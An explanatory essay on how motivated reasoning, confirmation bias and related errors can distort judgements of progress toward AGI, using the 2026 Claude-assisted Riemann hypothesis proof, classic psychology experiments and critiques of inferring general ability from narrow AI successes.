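# Motivated reasoning in judging progress toward artificial general intelligence

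## What is motivated reasoning, and where can it enter a judgement about AGI?

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how they seek, weigh or recall evidence, usually without their noticing. Psychologists have studied it mostly in politics, health and people's views of themselves. It can also affect judgements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so people use particular results to infer how close AGI is, and they have many results to choose from.

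On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and through them the distribution of the prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied to a post about the hypothesis on the social network X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far outstrips human abilities and speeds up technical change. According to El Cronista (2026), he named no model and gave no specific evidence in his reply, though a day earlier he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence.

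Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Musk within hours. He wrote that cars still cannot drive at "level 5", meaning without human help in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk has billions of hours of data to train on. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and concluded, "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV reproduced the post in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

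The proof has held up so far. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science reported in *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians at Waterloo and MIT had run their own checks with good results.

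The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation for human readers but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution, as The Week reported in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Its rules would make Alpöge wait in any case, because they require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a delay of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. None of this gives much reason to doubt the result. Musk and LeCun dispute how much follows from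 it.

### AGI and the vocabulary of testing

No agreed test for AGI exists because researchers disagree about which human abilities count, how well a system must perform them and whether it matters how the system learned. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that are essential under others.

Musk's use of the word "superintelligence" adds a second difficulty. Musser treats the level of an ability as separate from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn by predicting text) were barely articulate but general. On this view, Musk and LeCun can both have their facts right, because the proof is mainly evidence about level and LeCun's cars and robots are mainly evidence about generality.

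A narrow system, such as a chess program, works only on a limited family of tasks, or nobody has shown that it works on more. The term is easy to misapply to the Riemann case. One proof is narrow evidence, but the model that helped to find it belongs to a family of general-purpose chatbots, so the narrowness of the achievement does not show that the system is narrow.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, likened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a benchmark result, the top score that OpenAI's model o3 reached in December 2024 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The Riemann hypothesis would make a poor benchmark because it is a single problem, and now that the proof is public, no later model can be tested on it afresh.

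During a test, a model also runs inside a harness, the software that determines its tools, memory and input. A model that can call a proof checker after every step will usually score higher than the same model without one, and a headline may report either score under the model's name.

### Motivated reasoning and its neighbours

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people bring to mind. She also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they still need a justification that seems reasonable to them. This need may limit judgements about AGI less than other judgements, because AI systems' abilities are so uneven that people can usually find a plausible reason to conclude that AGI is near, or that it is far off, without much effort.

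Suppose an engineer has spent six years on a robot that folds laundry, and she hopes its method will turn out to be general. The robot folds shirts in a kitchen it has never been in, and she takes this as a sign of generality. It then fails with towels, and she blames the camera. She sincerely believes both judgements, and each is defensible on its own. But if the robot had succeeded with towels and failed with shirts, she would have blamed the camera for the shirts. A critic who has built a career on the claim that such robots cannot generalise may just as sincerely do the reverse, and attribute the success with shirts to memorised training data before he has looked at the data.

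If the head of the engineer's company privately expects general-purpose robots in fifteen years but tells investors five, he is engaging in strategic overstatement, which means knowingly claiming more than he believes in order to gain something. People can also understate for gain, as when a lobbyist who thinks a system is powerful describes it to legislators as a toy. Showing the engineer that her standards are uneven might change her mind, but the same approach wouldn't work on the executive, because his private estimate may already be sound.

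Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wants the belief to be true. For example, a safety researcher who expects AGI within three years and dreads it might read every new benchmark record as support for her view and forget the tests on which models stalled. People often confuse confirmation bias with motivated reasoning because most people like being right, but this researcher favours evidence for a conclusion she hopes is false.

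A forecast can also be wrong through honest error. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasts put a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before Alpöge announced one. His partial explanation is that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, so the published figure lags behind what they would say if asked that day. Some may also have wanted the problem to remain for humans to solve, but the lag alone would produce an error in the same direction.

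Misleading evidence is hardest to spot when nobody meant it to mislead. Suppose forty teams each try a model on a famous open problem. Three succeed and announce it, while the other thirty-seven sensibly publish nothing because they have no result to write up. A reader of the news sees three successes in three reported attempts, when the true rate is under 8 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of dangerously advanced AI, raises a version of this worry in a post that thezvi quotes. He writes that before November, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving those famous problems that happened to be easier for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis escapes this objection because people had singled it out beforehand. That is a fair answer about selection among mathematical problems, but someone might still ask whether mathematics as a whole is easier for AI than other work.

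All of these can look alike from the outside, because each can leave a person more confident than the evidence warrants. Calling something motivated reasoning is a claim about what went on in someone's mind, so it needs its own evidence, such as signs that the person changes their standard of proof depending on the answer. One exchange on X cannot provide that evidence, and nothing in it shows that either Musk or LeCun was biased.

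### Five points at which a wish can act

People's wishes can affect how they choose a test, run it, interpret the result, define AGI and state a forecast.

The choice of test can do much to decide a judgement about AGI before anyone runs the test. A person who hopes that AGI is near may think first of mathematics, where AI has lately done very well, while a person who hopes that it is far off may think of cooking and driving. Knowing when someone chose a test helps to detect this bias, because nobody can pick a test to suit a result that does not exist yet. LeCun was already using self-driving cars as a test in April 2024, before the proof, when he argued that AI systems smarter than humans could learn to drive in under a day, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the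 obvious warning sign, though that doesn't show whether Musk had named it. An early date is only partial protection, since someone can commit to a test years ahead precisely because he expects machines to fail it for a long time, or to pass it soon.

Running the test involves many small decisions, such as which harness to use, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. A team that hopes for a high score will look for a bug after a bad run but accept a good run as it stands. A sceptic can be just as careless, judging a model by a screenshot of its answer to a single question. One of LeCun's critics on X told him that he sounded like the critic had in 2024, when the critic mocked ChatGPT for failing to count the letter R in "strawberry". The checking of the Riemann proof left little room for such bias, which is unusual for claims about AI. Third parties wrote some of the checkers, in different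 programming languages. Two others have a mathematical guarantee that, if we take set theory for granted, they will never pass an invalid proof.

People still have to interpret a result once it is in, and even a verified proof leaves a lot open. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting. He also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of one area of mathematics on which the argument depends. A sceptic can accurately quote the first statement, and an enthusiast the other two. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang argues that the proof puts AI beyond the intellectual difficulty of nearly every human field, and that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. To conclude this from one theorem, he has to assume, among other things,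 that what is hardest for people is also hardest for machines. LeCun's comparison also depends on assumptions. One reply to him was that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training before the 20 hours of driving practice, and how much those years should count is a matter of judgement.

Motivated reasoning can also enter through the definition of AGI, because a person who dislikes a result can change what it was supposed to show. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, first at chess and then at Go, to keep the two apart, and that leading AI companies now try to collapse it. In their November posts, Musk gave no criterion for superintelligence, while LeCun implied one, level-5 driving and the skills of a child, but didn't say whether a machine that met it would change his mind.

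Forecasts come last in this sequence, but they also affect later judgements, because people who have made a public forecast would like it to come true. In 2024 Musk said that AI could be smarter than humans by 2026, and LeCun replied that it would take "a while". Both therefore had a prediction on record when news of the proof came. Each had something to hope for, but that doesn't show that the hope affected what he wrote. A wish can influence a forecast's date or probability, and also its wording, since a phrase like "within reach" is too vague for anyone to score later. The mathematician Terence Tao's forecast was easier to check. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, he said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050", and even with the "maybe", anyone can work out how far off he was.

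## How strong is the evidence that wishes bend judgement, even among scientists?

Experiments leave little doubt that wishes can affect what people conclude, but the size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain. In the most convincing experiments, researchers randomly assign people a conclusion to wish for and then observe how they interpret the evidence. Many famous experiments instead compare people who already disagree, who usually differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes.

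### How a wish could act

Early social psychologists assumed that people often believe what they want to believe. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment meant to show this had another explanation. People might draw flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, answered the critics by describing how wishes could influence beliefs through ordinary thinking.

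Kunda distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, so they use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer, so they favour the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. Someone can have both goals at once. In one experiment she reviews, people watched a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date and remembered more about that person, but also liked that person better than the other two.

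According to Kunda, a student who wants to believe that he will do well at university tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. He searches his memory for support, so he recalls more of his successes than his failures. He may also form a new theory, such as that stubborn people like him make good students. He accepts the conclusion only if the case holds up. He doesn't notice that he searched only for support, or that he could have built the opposite case from the same memories if he had wished for a different conclusion.

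Kunda and two colleagues tested whether wishes affect memory by leading some people to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. People who had heard introversion praised recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives, and recalled them faster, than people who had heard extraversion praised. But the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised.

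What people remember about themselves limits what they can justify believing, and another experiment suggests that what they know about others does too. White men who expected to date a white woman did not rate her as more likeable than men who expected only a brief meeting. The experimenters had told them little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours. Kunda's explanation is that the men knew too little about her to justify a more favourable view.

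### Harsher standards for unwelcome results

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on unequal standards. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design in detail. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students saw the results first and then the methods, with criticisms. They rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8.

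Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people. The average ratings of quality were:

| Invented study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Death penalty does not deter | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Both times, each side had a higher opinion of the study that supported its view. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it has replicated well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect with essays on two controversial issues.

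Lord and his colleagues also made the bolder claim that people who read mixed evidence end up further apart. By the end of their experiment, students who supported capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. But after reading only a study's results, both groups reported moving towards that study's findings. They reported moving apart only after reading the details and the criticisms.

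Guess and Coppock think the original design could not support the bolder claim, because everyone read the same mixed evidence and there was no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read for each side, supporters and opponents alike moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can call a study bad and still learn from it. They add that no replication found polarisation when it measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation does happen but is infrequent.

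In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop checking a result. They told subjects that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Each subject put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited longer before accepting the result.

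In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. This bias is hard to notice in oneself, because it is reasonable to check an unwelcome argument carefully, and the mistake is in not checking welcome ones the same way.

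Scientists are supposed to put personal biases aside, a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called disinterestedness (MacCoun, 1998). Jonathan Koehler tested how well they do this in a 1993 paper, *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. He gave research reports to advanced science graduate students and, in a separate study, to practising scientists on opposite sides of a scientific controversy. Both groups rated a report more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with strong beliefs, and larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

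Experiments on peer review have produced similar results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two versions of a manuscript. The versions differed only in whether student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly more highly when the activists did better. More recently, Norwegian researchers judged an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. They rated its design more highly when the study reached a left-liberal conclusion, although the design was the same in every version.

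Scientific training therefore doesn't remove the tendency to grade a method by its result. It is less clear that wishes are responsible.

### The objection from prior beliefs

A reader who expects a result to be false has good reason to suspect the study that reports it. A physicist who is shown a perpetual-motion machine is right to look for a hidden battery. Similarly, if an AI model suddenly scores 95 per cent on a planning benchmark, someone with solid evidence that it plans badly should wonder whether the questions were in its training data.

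Readers who don't mind which way a result goes can still judge the same report very differently. Suppose two such referees agree that four in five of a laboratory's reports are sound, that a sound report is always right, and that an unsound one is right half the time. The laboratory now reports that a certain effect does not exist. Before reading the report, one referee put the chance that the effect exists at 90 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the first should put the chance that this report is sound at about 44 per cent, and the second at about 88 per cent. Even so, the first referee's belief in the effect should fall from 90 to 50 per cent. Guess and Coppock saw something close to this in people who thought poorly of a study but still moved towards its conclusion.

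Kunda accepted that many of the experiments in her review were open to this objection, including the one on capital punishment. It may also apply to the saliva test, because most students have good reason to think they are healthy, so bad news should surprise them. Koehler noted that the behaviour of the scientists in his study might be defensible in Bayesian terms. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised the same objection to research on political reasoning in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Experimenters often infer motivation when supporters of the two parties respond differently to the same information, but those supporters also start with different beliefs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of motivation.

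Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, cites the political scientist Andrew Little for the point that when a conclusion fits someone's earlier beliefs, we often can't tell from the conclusion how they reached it. An analyst who weighs the evidence fairly and one who searches for support can reach the same answer.

This defence has limits. A person's prior belief may come from years of wishful reading, and an experiment that starts today can't detect that. The defence also applies less well to referees. If every referee marks down results for being surprising, researchers in a field will take a long time to discover what they have got wrong. An editor who asks a referee whether a study's randomisation was adequate wants an assessment of the randomisation, and she can add her own view of how plausible the result is.

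### A worked example

The engineer from the previous section, who hopes her laundry-folding robot's method will prove general, shows how much unequal treatment of evidence matters. Suppose she at first gives the claim that the method works in most homes a 20 per cent chance of being true. She tests the robot in ten homes it has never been in. The robot should succeed in 75 per cent of such homes if the claim is true and in 25 per cent if it is false.

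The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here, a success has a ratio of 75/25, or 3, and a failure has a ratio of 25/75, or 1/3. To update, she converts her probability to odds and multiplies by the ratio for each result, assuming the trials are independent. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

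The robot succeeds in five homes and fails in five. A fair reader multiplies his odds by 3 for each success and by 1/3 for each failure. These cancel, so he stays at 20 per cent. The engineer gives the successes full weight but partly blames the camera for the failures, so she multiplies her odds by 1/1.5 for each failure instead of 1/3. Each pair of one success and one failure then multiplies her odds by 3 × 1/1.5 = 2. After five pairs, her odds have risen from 0.25 to 8, a probability of about 89 per cent.

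A critic who gives failures full weight but reads each success as only 1.5 makes the mirror-image mistake. Each pair halves his odds.

| Pairs of results seen | Fair reader | Discounts failures | Discounts successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 0.8% |

The engineer lowers her confidence after each failure, but by too little, so she can truthfully say that she takes bad news into account. More evidence of the same mixed kind makes her judgement worse, and after ten pairs her confidence would be above 99 per cent.

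The Bayesian objection also applies to the engineer. Suppose she had sincerely expected the task to be harder, with a general method succeeding in only three homes in seven and a non-general method in only one. A success would still have a likelihood ratio of 3, and a failure would have a ratio of (4/7)/(6/7) = 2/3, which equals the 1/1.5 she used. Five successes in ten would then be more than she would have expected on either hypothesis, and 89 per cent would be the right answer.

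We therefore can't tell from her final number whether she was biased. It would help to know what she expected before the trials. If she wrote down 75 and 25 per cent beforehand and brought up the camera only after the failures, she changed her standard once she had seen the results. If she can show from the robot's logs that the camera failed in those homes, she may have had a good reason to change her standard. She should then also check the logs of the successful trials for any help the robot wasn't supposed to have.

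### Experiments that hand out the wish

An experimenter can separate the effect of wishes from that of beliefs by assigning people a wish at random, in a way that carries no information about the right answer. The two groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so if they judge the same evidence differently, the difference must come from the assigned wish. Researchers also need to show how the wish affects judgement. Kahan warns in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that without a demonstrated mechanism the explanation becomes circular, because the only evidence that someone holds a belief for its usefulness is that the belief is useful.

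William Klein and Kunda ran an experiment of this kind in 1989. People expecting to play a history trivia game watched a man get a perfect score on sample questions. Some expected him to be their partner, and so had reason to want him to be good, while others expected him to be their opponent. The first group rated him better at history than the second did. The second group still rated him above average, as Kunda's limit predicts, but they thought, more than the first group did, that the average student would do well at the task and that luck mattered. People do much the same when they dislike a machine's perfect score and decide that the test must have been easy.

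A wish can also affect which statistical rules people use. Kunda describes an experiment in which people judged how likely it was that a green cab had caused a hit-and-run accident, given a witness who said it had and information about how common green cabs were. People usually ignore how common the cabs are. When asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they used this information and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Kunda cautioned that the "lawyers" may have thought harder about everything. To rule that out, she wrote, an experiment would have to show that people with the same goal use a rule when it helps them and drop it when it hurts, or that people with opposite goals use different but equally complex rules.

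Researchers can't always assign what people wish were true, but a comparison group can help rule out other explanations. In 1987 Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, or among women when the article described the risk as minor. Prior beliefs alone can't easily explain this pattern, though heavy and light consumers may still differ in other ways.

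Together, these experiments address the objection critics raised in the 1970s by showing that wishes can affect judgement even when beliefs start out equal. But the participants mostly judged strangers, health scares and games, so we can only infer how far the results apply to a researcher who has spent a career on AI. Her career may matter more to her than a trivia game would. That could strengthen the bias, because she has more to lose if she is wrong, or weaken it, because she has more reason to want to know the truth.

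### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

Desirability bias, judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, is the form of wishful thinking that matters most for forecasts. In 1951 an experimenter asked children whether they expected to draw a picture card from a mixed pack. The children knew how many pictures were in the pack and took this into account, but more of them still said yes when a picture would win them a point than when it would lose them one. Later studies found the same bias in adults.

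Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed experiments on whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). Most of the support for this bias came from card games in which people predict outright how a chance event will turn out. The evidence that wishes raise the probabilities people state was much weaker. In 2010 Windschitl, Krizan and two colleagues ran five experiments that suggested a reason. People were often realistic about the chances, but when they had to guess and had no basis for choosing, they guessed the outcome they wanted. Forecasters who give a percentage may therefore be less prone to this bias than commentators who announce that something will or won't happen.

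In a 2017 study, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay asked 900 people whom they wanted to win the 2016 American presidential election and whom they expected to win, then showed them new evidence about the likely winner. People changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it fitted what they had expected. There was little sign of a separate confirmation bias. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between parties because it separates hopes from expectations. However, the study did not assign hopes at random, and people who wanted different candidates may have trusted different sources.

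In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues controlled what people had to fear. In five experiments, 1,714 people identified patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying them more for correct answers helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. The bias disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it. So desirability bias is real, but it depends on the kind of judgement, the clarity of the evidence and perhaps on fear more than on hope.

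### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Psychology experiments usually last less than an hour and concern questions that the subjects don't study for a living. In 2018, Nate Breznau and two colleagues began a project that studied researchers doing their own kind of work. They gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same data and asked them to find out whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before the analysis, they asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then reproduced a published study that had found no effect, and extended it as they thought best.

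The researchers produced 1,253 statistical models, and the results varied widely. At the 10th percentile of the estimates, a rise of one percentage point in immigrants' share of the population was associated with a 7-point fall in support for welfare. At the 90th percentile, it was associated with a 5-point rise. In their first paper, published in 2022, Breznau and his colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain this variation.

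George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Breznau reopened the question in their January 2026 paper. The 2022 analysis had tested for an effect of the teams' views while holding their modelling choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect, because ideology would act through those choices. If a team that favours immigration picks a model that gives a positive answer, controlling for the model removes the effect of the team's views.

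Thirty-one teams were classed as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. The raw averages were close, at +1.4 points for pro-immigration teams, −0.8 for moderate ones and −1.9 for anti-immigration ones. Adjusting for discipline, skill, experience and team size widened the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams to 8.5 points (standard error 3.1). Five modelling choices accounted for about two-thirds of that gap, including whether to count the immigrants living in a country or those arriving each year. Other participants, who reviewed each team's methods without seeing its results, gave moderate teams the highest marks.

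Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88 per cent of them, at the fairly lenient threshold of p < 0.10. PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results* adds that this convinced Breznau of a correlation he had at first doubted. Borjas and Breznau called the evidence exploratory and acknowledged that nobody had designed the experiment to test for ideology, that only nine teams were anti-immigration, and that the data could not show whether anyone had steered towards a result, consciously or not.

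Later that year, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers but traced the result to what they call a coding error. Borjas and Breznau's coding of some variables effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also vanished when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

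The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains how four teams could have no influence on the estimate. The adjustment for discipline in effect compares teams with others of the same disciplinary make-up, so a team that is alone in its category has no comparison to contribute. According to the post, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 specifications and found a significant effect in three, namely the one that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants.

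The post also quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's doubts about controlling for discipline. Without that control, the association between ideology and results was close to zero, and with it a clear one appeared. This can happen for good reasons, but it is rare, and they say the original paper doesn't explain why discipline should have been hiding the effect. A reader's comment under the post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might weaken support for welfare. They would welcome a negative estimate, so you can't tell from a researcher's stance on immigration laws which result he hoped for.

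Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. They call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say that their critics have offered no new evidence that requires a correction. They point out that they had already acknowledged the small sample and the limits of using data others had collected for another purpose.

The two counts of models, 883 and 84, are weaker evidence for either side than they look, because every model uses the same 71 teams and the counts depend on which models each pair of authors chose to run. A result that can depend on how four teams are grouped is weak support for ideological bias. It is equally weak support for the blog's title, because with only nine anti-immigration teams a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The spread of the estimates is better established. Competent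 researchers with the same data and question reached opposite answers, which leaves plenty of room for wishes to influence the results but doesn't show that they did.

Nobody could assign the 158 researchers their politics, but in a 2026 preprint on AI agents (models that plan and carry out an analysis themselves), Yang could change what the data appeared to be about. He gave four agents identical invented health records and told them that the exposure under study was alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "X". The agents concluded most often that the exposure caused cancer when it was labelled alcohol, which they already considered the most likely cause, and least often when it was labelled vaccination. Similar patterns appeared with elections and military forecasts. In the medical task, some agents also searched longer or chose different models depending on the label, though the evidence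 for this was weaker in the other tasks. Yang calls such selective analysis motivated reasoning, but confirmation bias is the closer term because the analysis favours what the agent already believes. Researchers who use one model to grade another should therefore hide which system produced the answers, because the grader may have expectations that did not come from its instructions.

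## When is success on a narrow task evidence of general ability?

Someone with no stake in AI would still have to decide how much a particular success shows. When people infer general ability from a single task, they usually rely on an argument like this one, though they rarely spell it out:

1. The system succeeds at task T.
2. People need ability A to do T.
3. So the system has A.
4. More of A leads to general intelligence, so AGI is now closer.

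Many people reasoned this way about chess in the early days of computing. According to Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, they assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play, because the only chess players they knew of were people. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs that searched through possible moves, a method that has little to do with general intelligence. Step 3 did not follow from steps 1 and 2, even though both were true.

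The blog post, from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, gives a newer example. Its author writes that five years earlier, almost anyone would have said that a top score on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school students take, required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 seemed to earn one with shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge.

### Where the steps can fail

Step 1 fails if the system didn't really do the task. A model may have been trained on the questions, or on similar ones, and only have to recall the answers. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a widely quoted measure of progress by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In 2025 the best models were at the level of tasks that take people one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics. An AI company could raise its score by training on similar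 material, even without meaning to.

People can also describe the task too generously. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) examined a claim by W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority, that an early geometry program had found a new proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem was an elementary one about the angles of an isosceles triangle, and that the proof went back to Pappus, in about 300 AD.

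A program may succeed at a narrow task because its engineers did the hard part themselves. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced a program that would play "highly creative" chess endgames, with combinations as difficult as any on record. Dreyfus noted that it handled only endgames in which the attacker keeps giving check, which greatly reduces the number of moves to consider. He made a similar point about programs that imitated investment bankers. Working out the rules for choosing shares took intelligence, but people had already done that, and a program needed no intelligence to apply them.

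Step 3 can fail even when the system really did succeed without help. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes shortcut learning, in which a system learns statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might do well on a reading test by choosing whichever answer shares the most words with the passage.

The usual check on step 3 is transfer, meaning success on tasks that differ from those the system was trained or tuned on. If a model really can read, it should also cope when the right answer uses none of the passage's words. But the new tasks have to differ in the right way. Second Thoughts compares language models to a tennis player who wins the French Open and then the other three Grand Slam tournaments. Her later wins are impressive, but they don't lead us to expect that she would win the Tour de France.

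### Names that assume the conclusion

A well-chosen name can make step 3 seem unnecessary. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that researchers gave to parts of their programs. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that the researcher instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Such names show how a wish can affect a judgement without any dishonesty, since the programmer chooses the name before there is anything to judge.

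Dreyfus had made a similar complaint a few years earlier in his book *What Computers Can't Do*. Daniel Bobrow of MIT had said that his problem-solving program understood English. Dreyfus replied that, in Bobrow's sense of the words, a machine would understand English if someone told it "You are on" and it then answered "Yes" to "Are you on?"

Mitchell applies McDermott's warning to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test, as with the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When a model beat the human score on such a benchmark, it had outperformed people on a limited set of questions, many of which allowed shortcuts, but headlines announced that it had outperformed them at understanding language.

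Wishful names are one of four fallacies that Mitchell thinks make people overconfident about AI. A second is the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Alexandr Wang relied on it when he argued from the Riemann hypothesis to every other field. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. Walking down a crowded pavement feels easy to people because they are unaware of how much their brains are doing. A third fallacy is the idea that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body. The fourth, that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, concerns step 4.

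### The first-step fallacy

Step 4 is the hardest to check because it is about systems that nobody has built yet. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel described how this kind of reasoning had misled researchers in machine translation. They made considerable progress in the first year, and many came to feel that a working system was close. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel calls this an illusion, because the researchers had solved many problems but only the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Researchers naturally solve the easy problems first, so the share they have solved is a poor measure of how much work is left.

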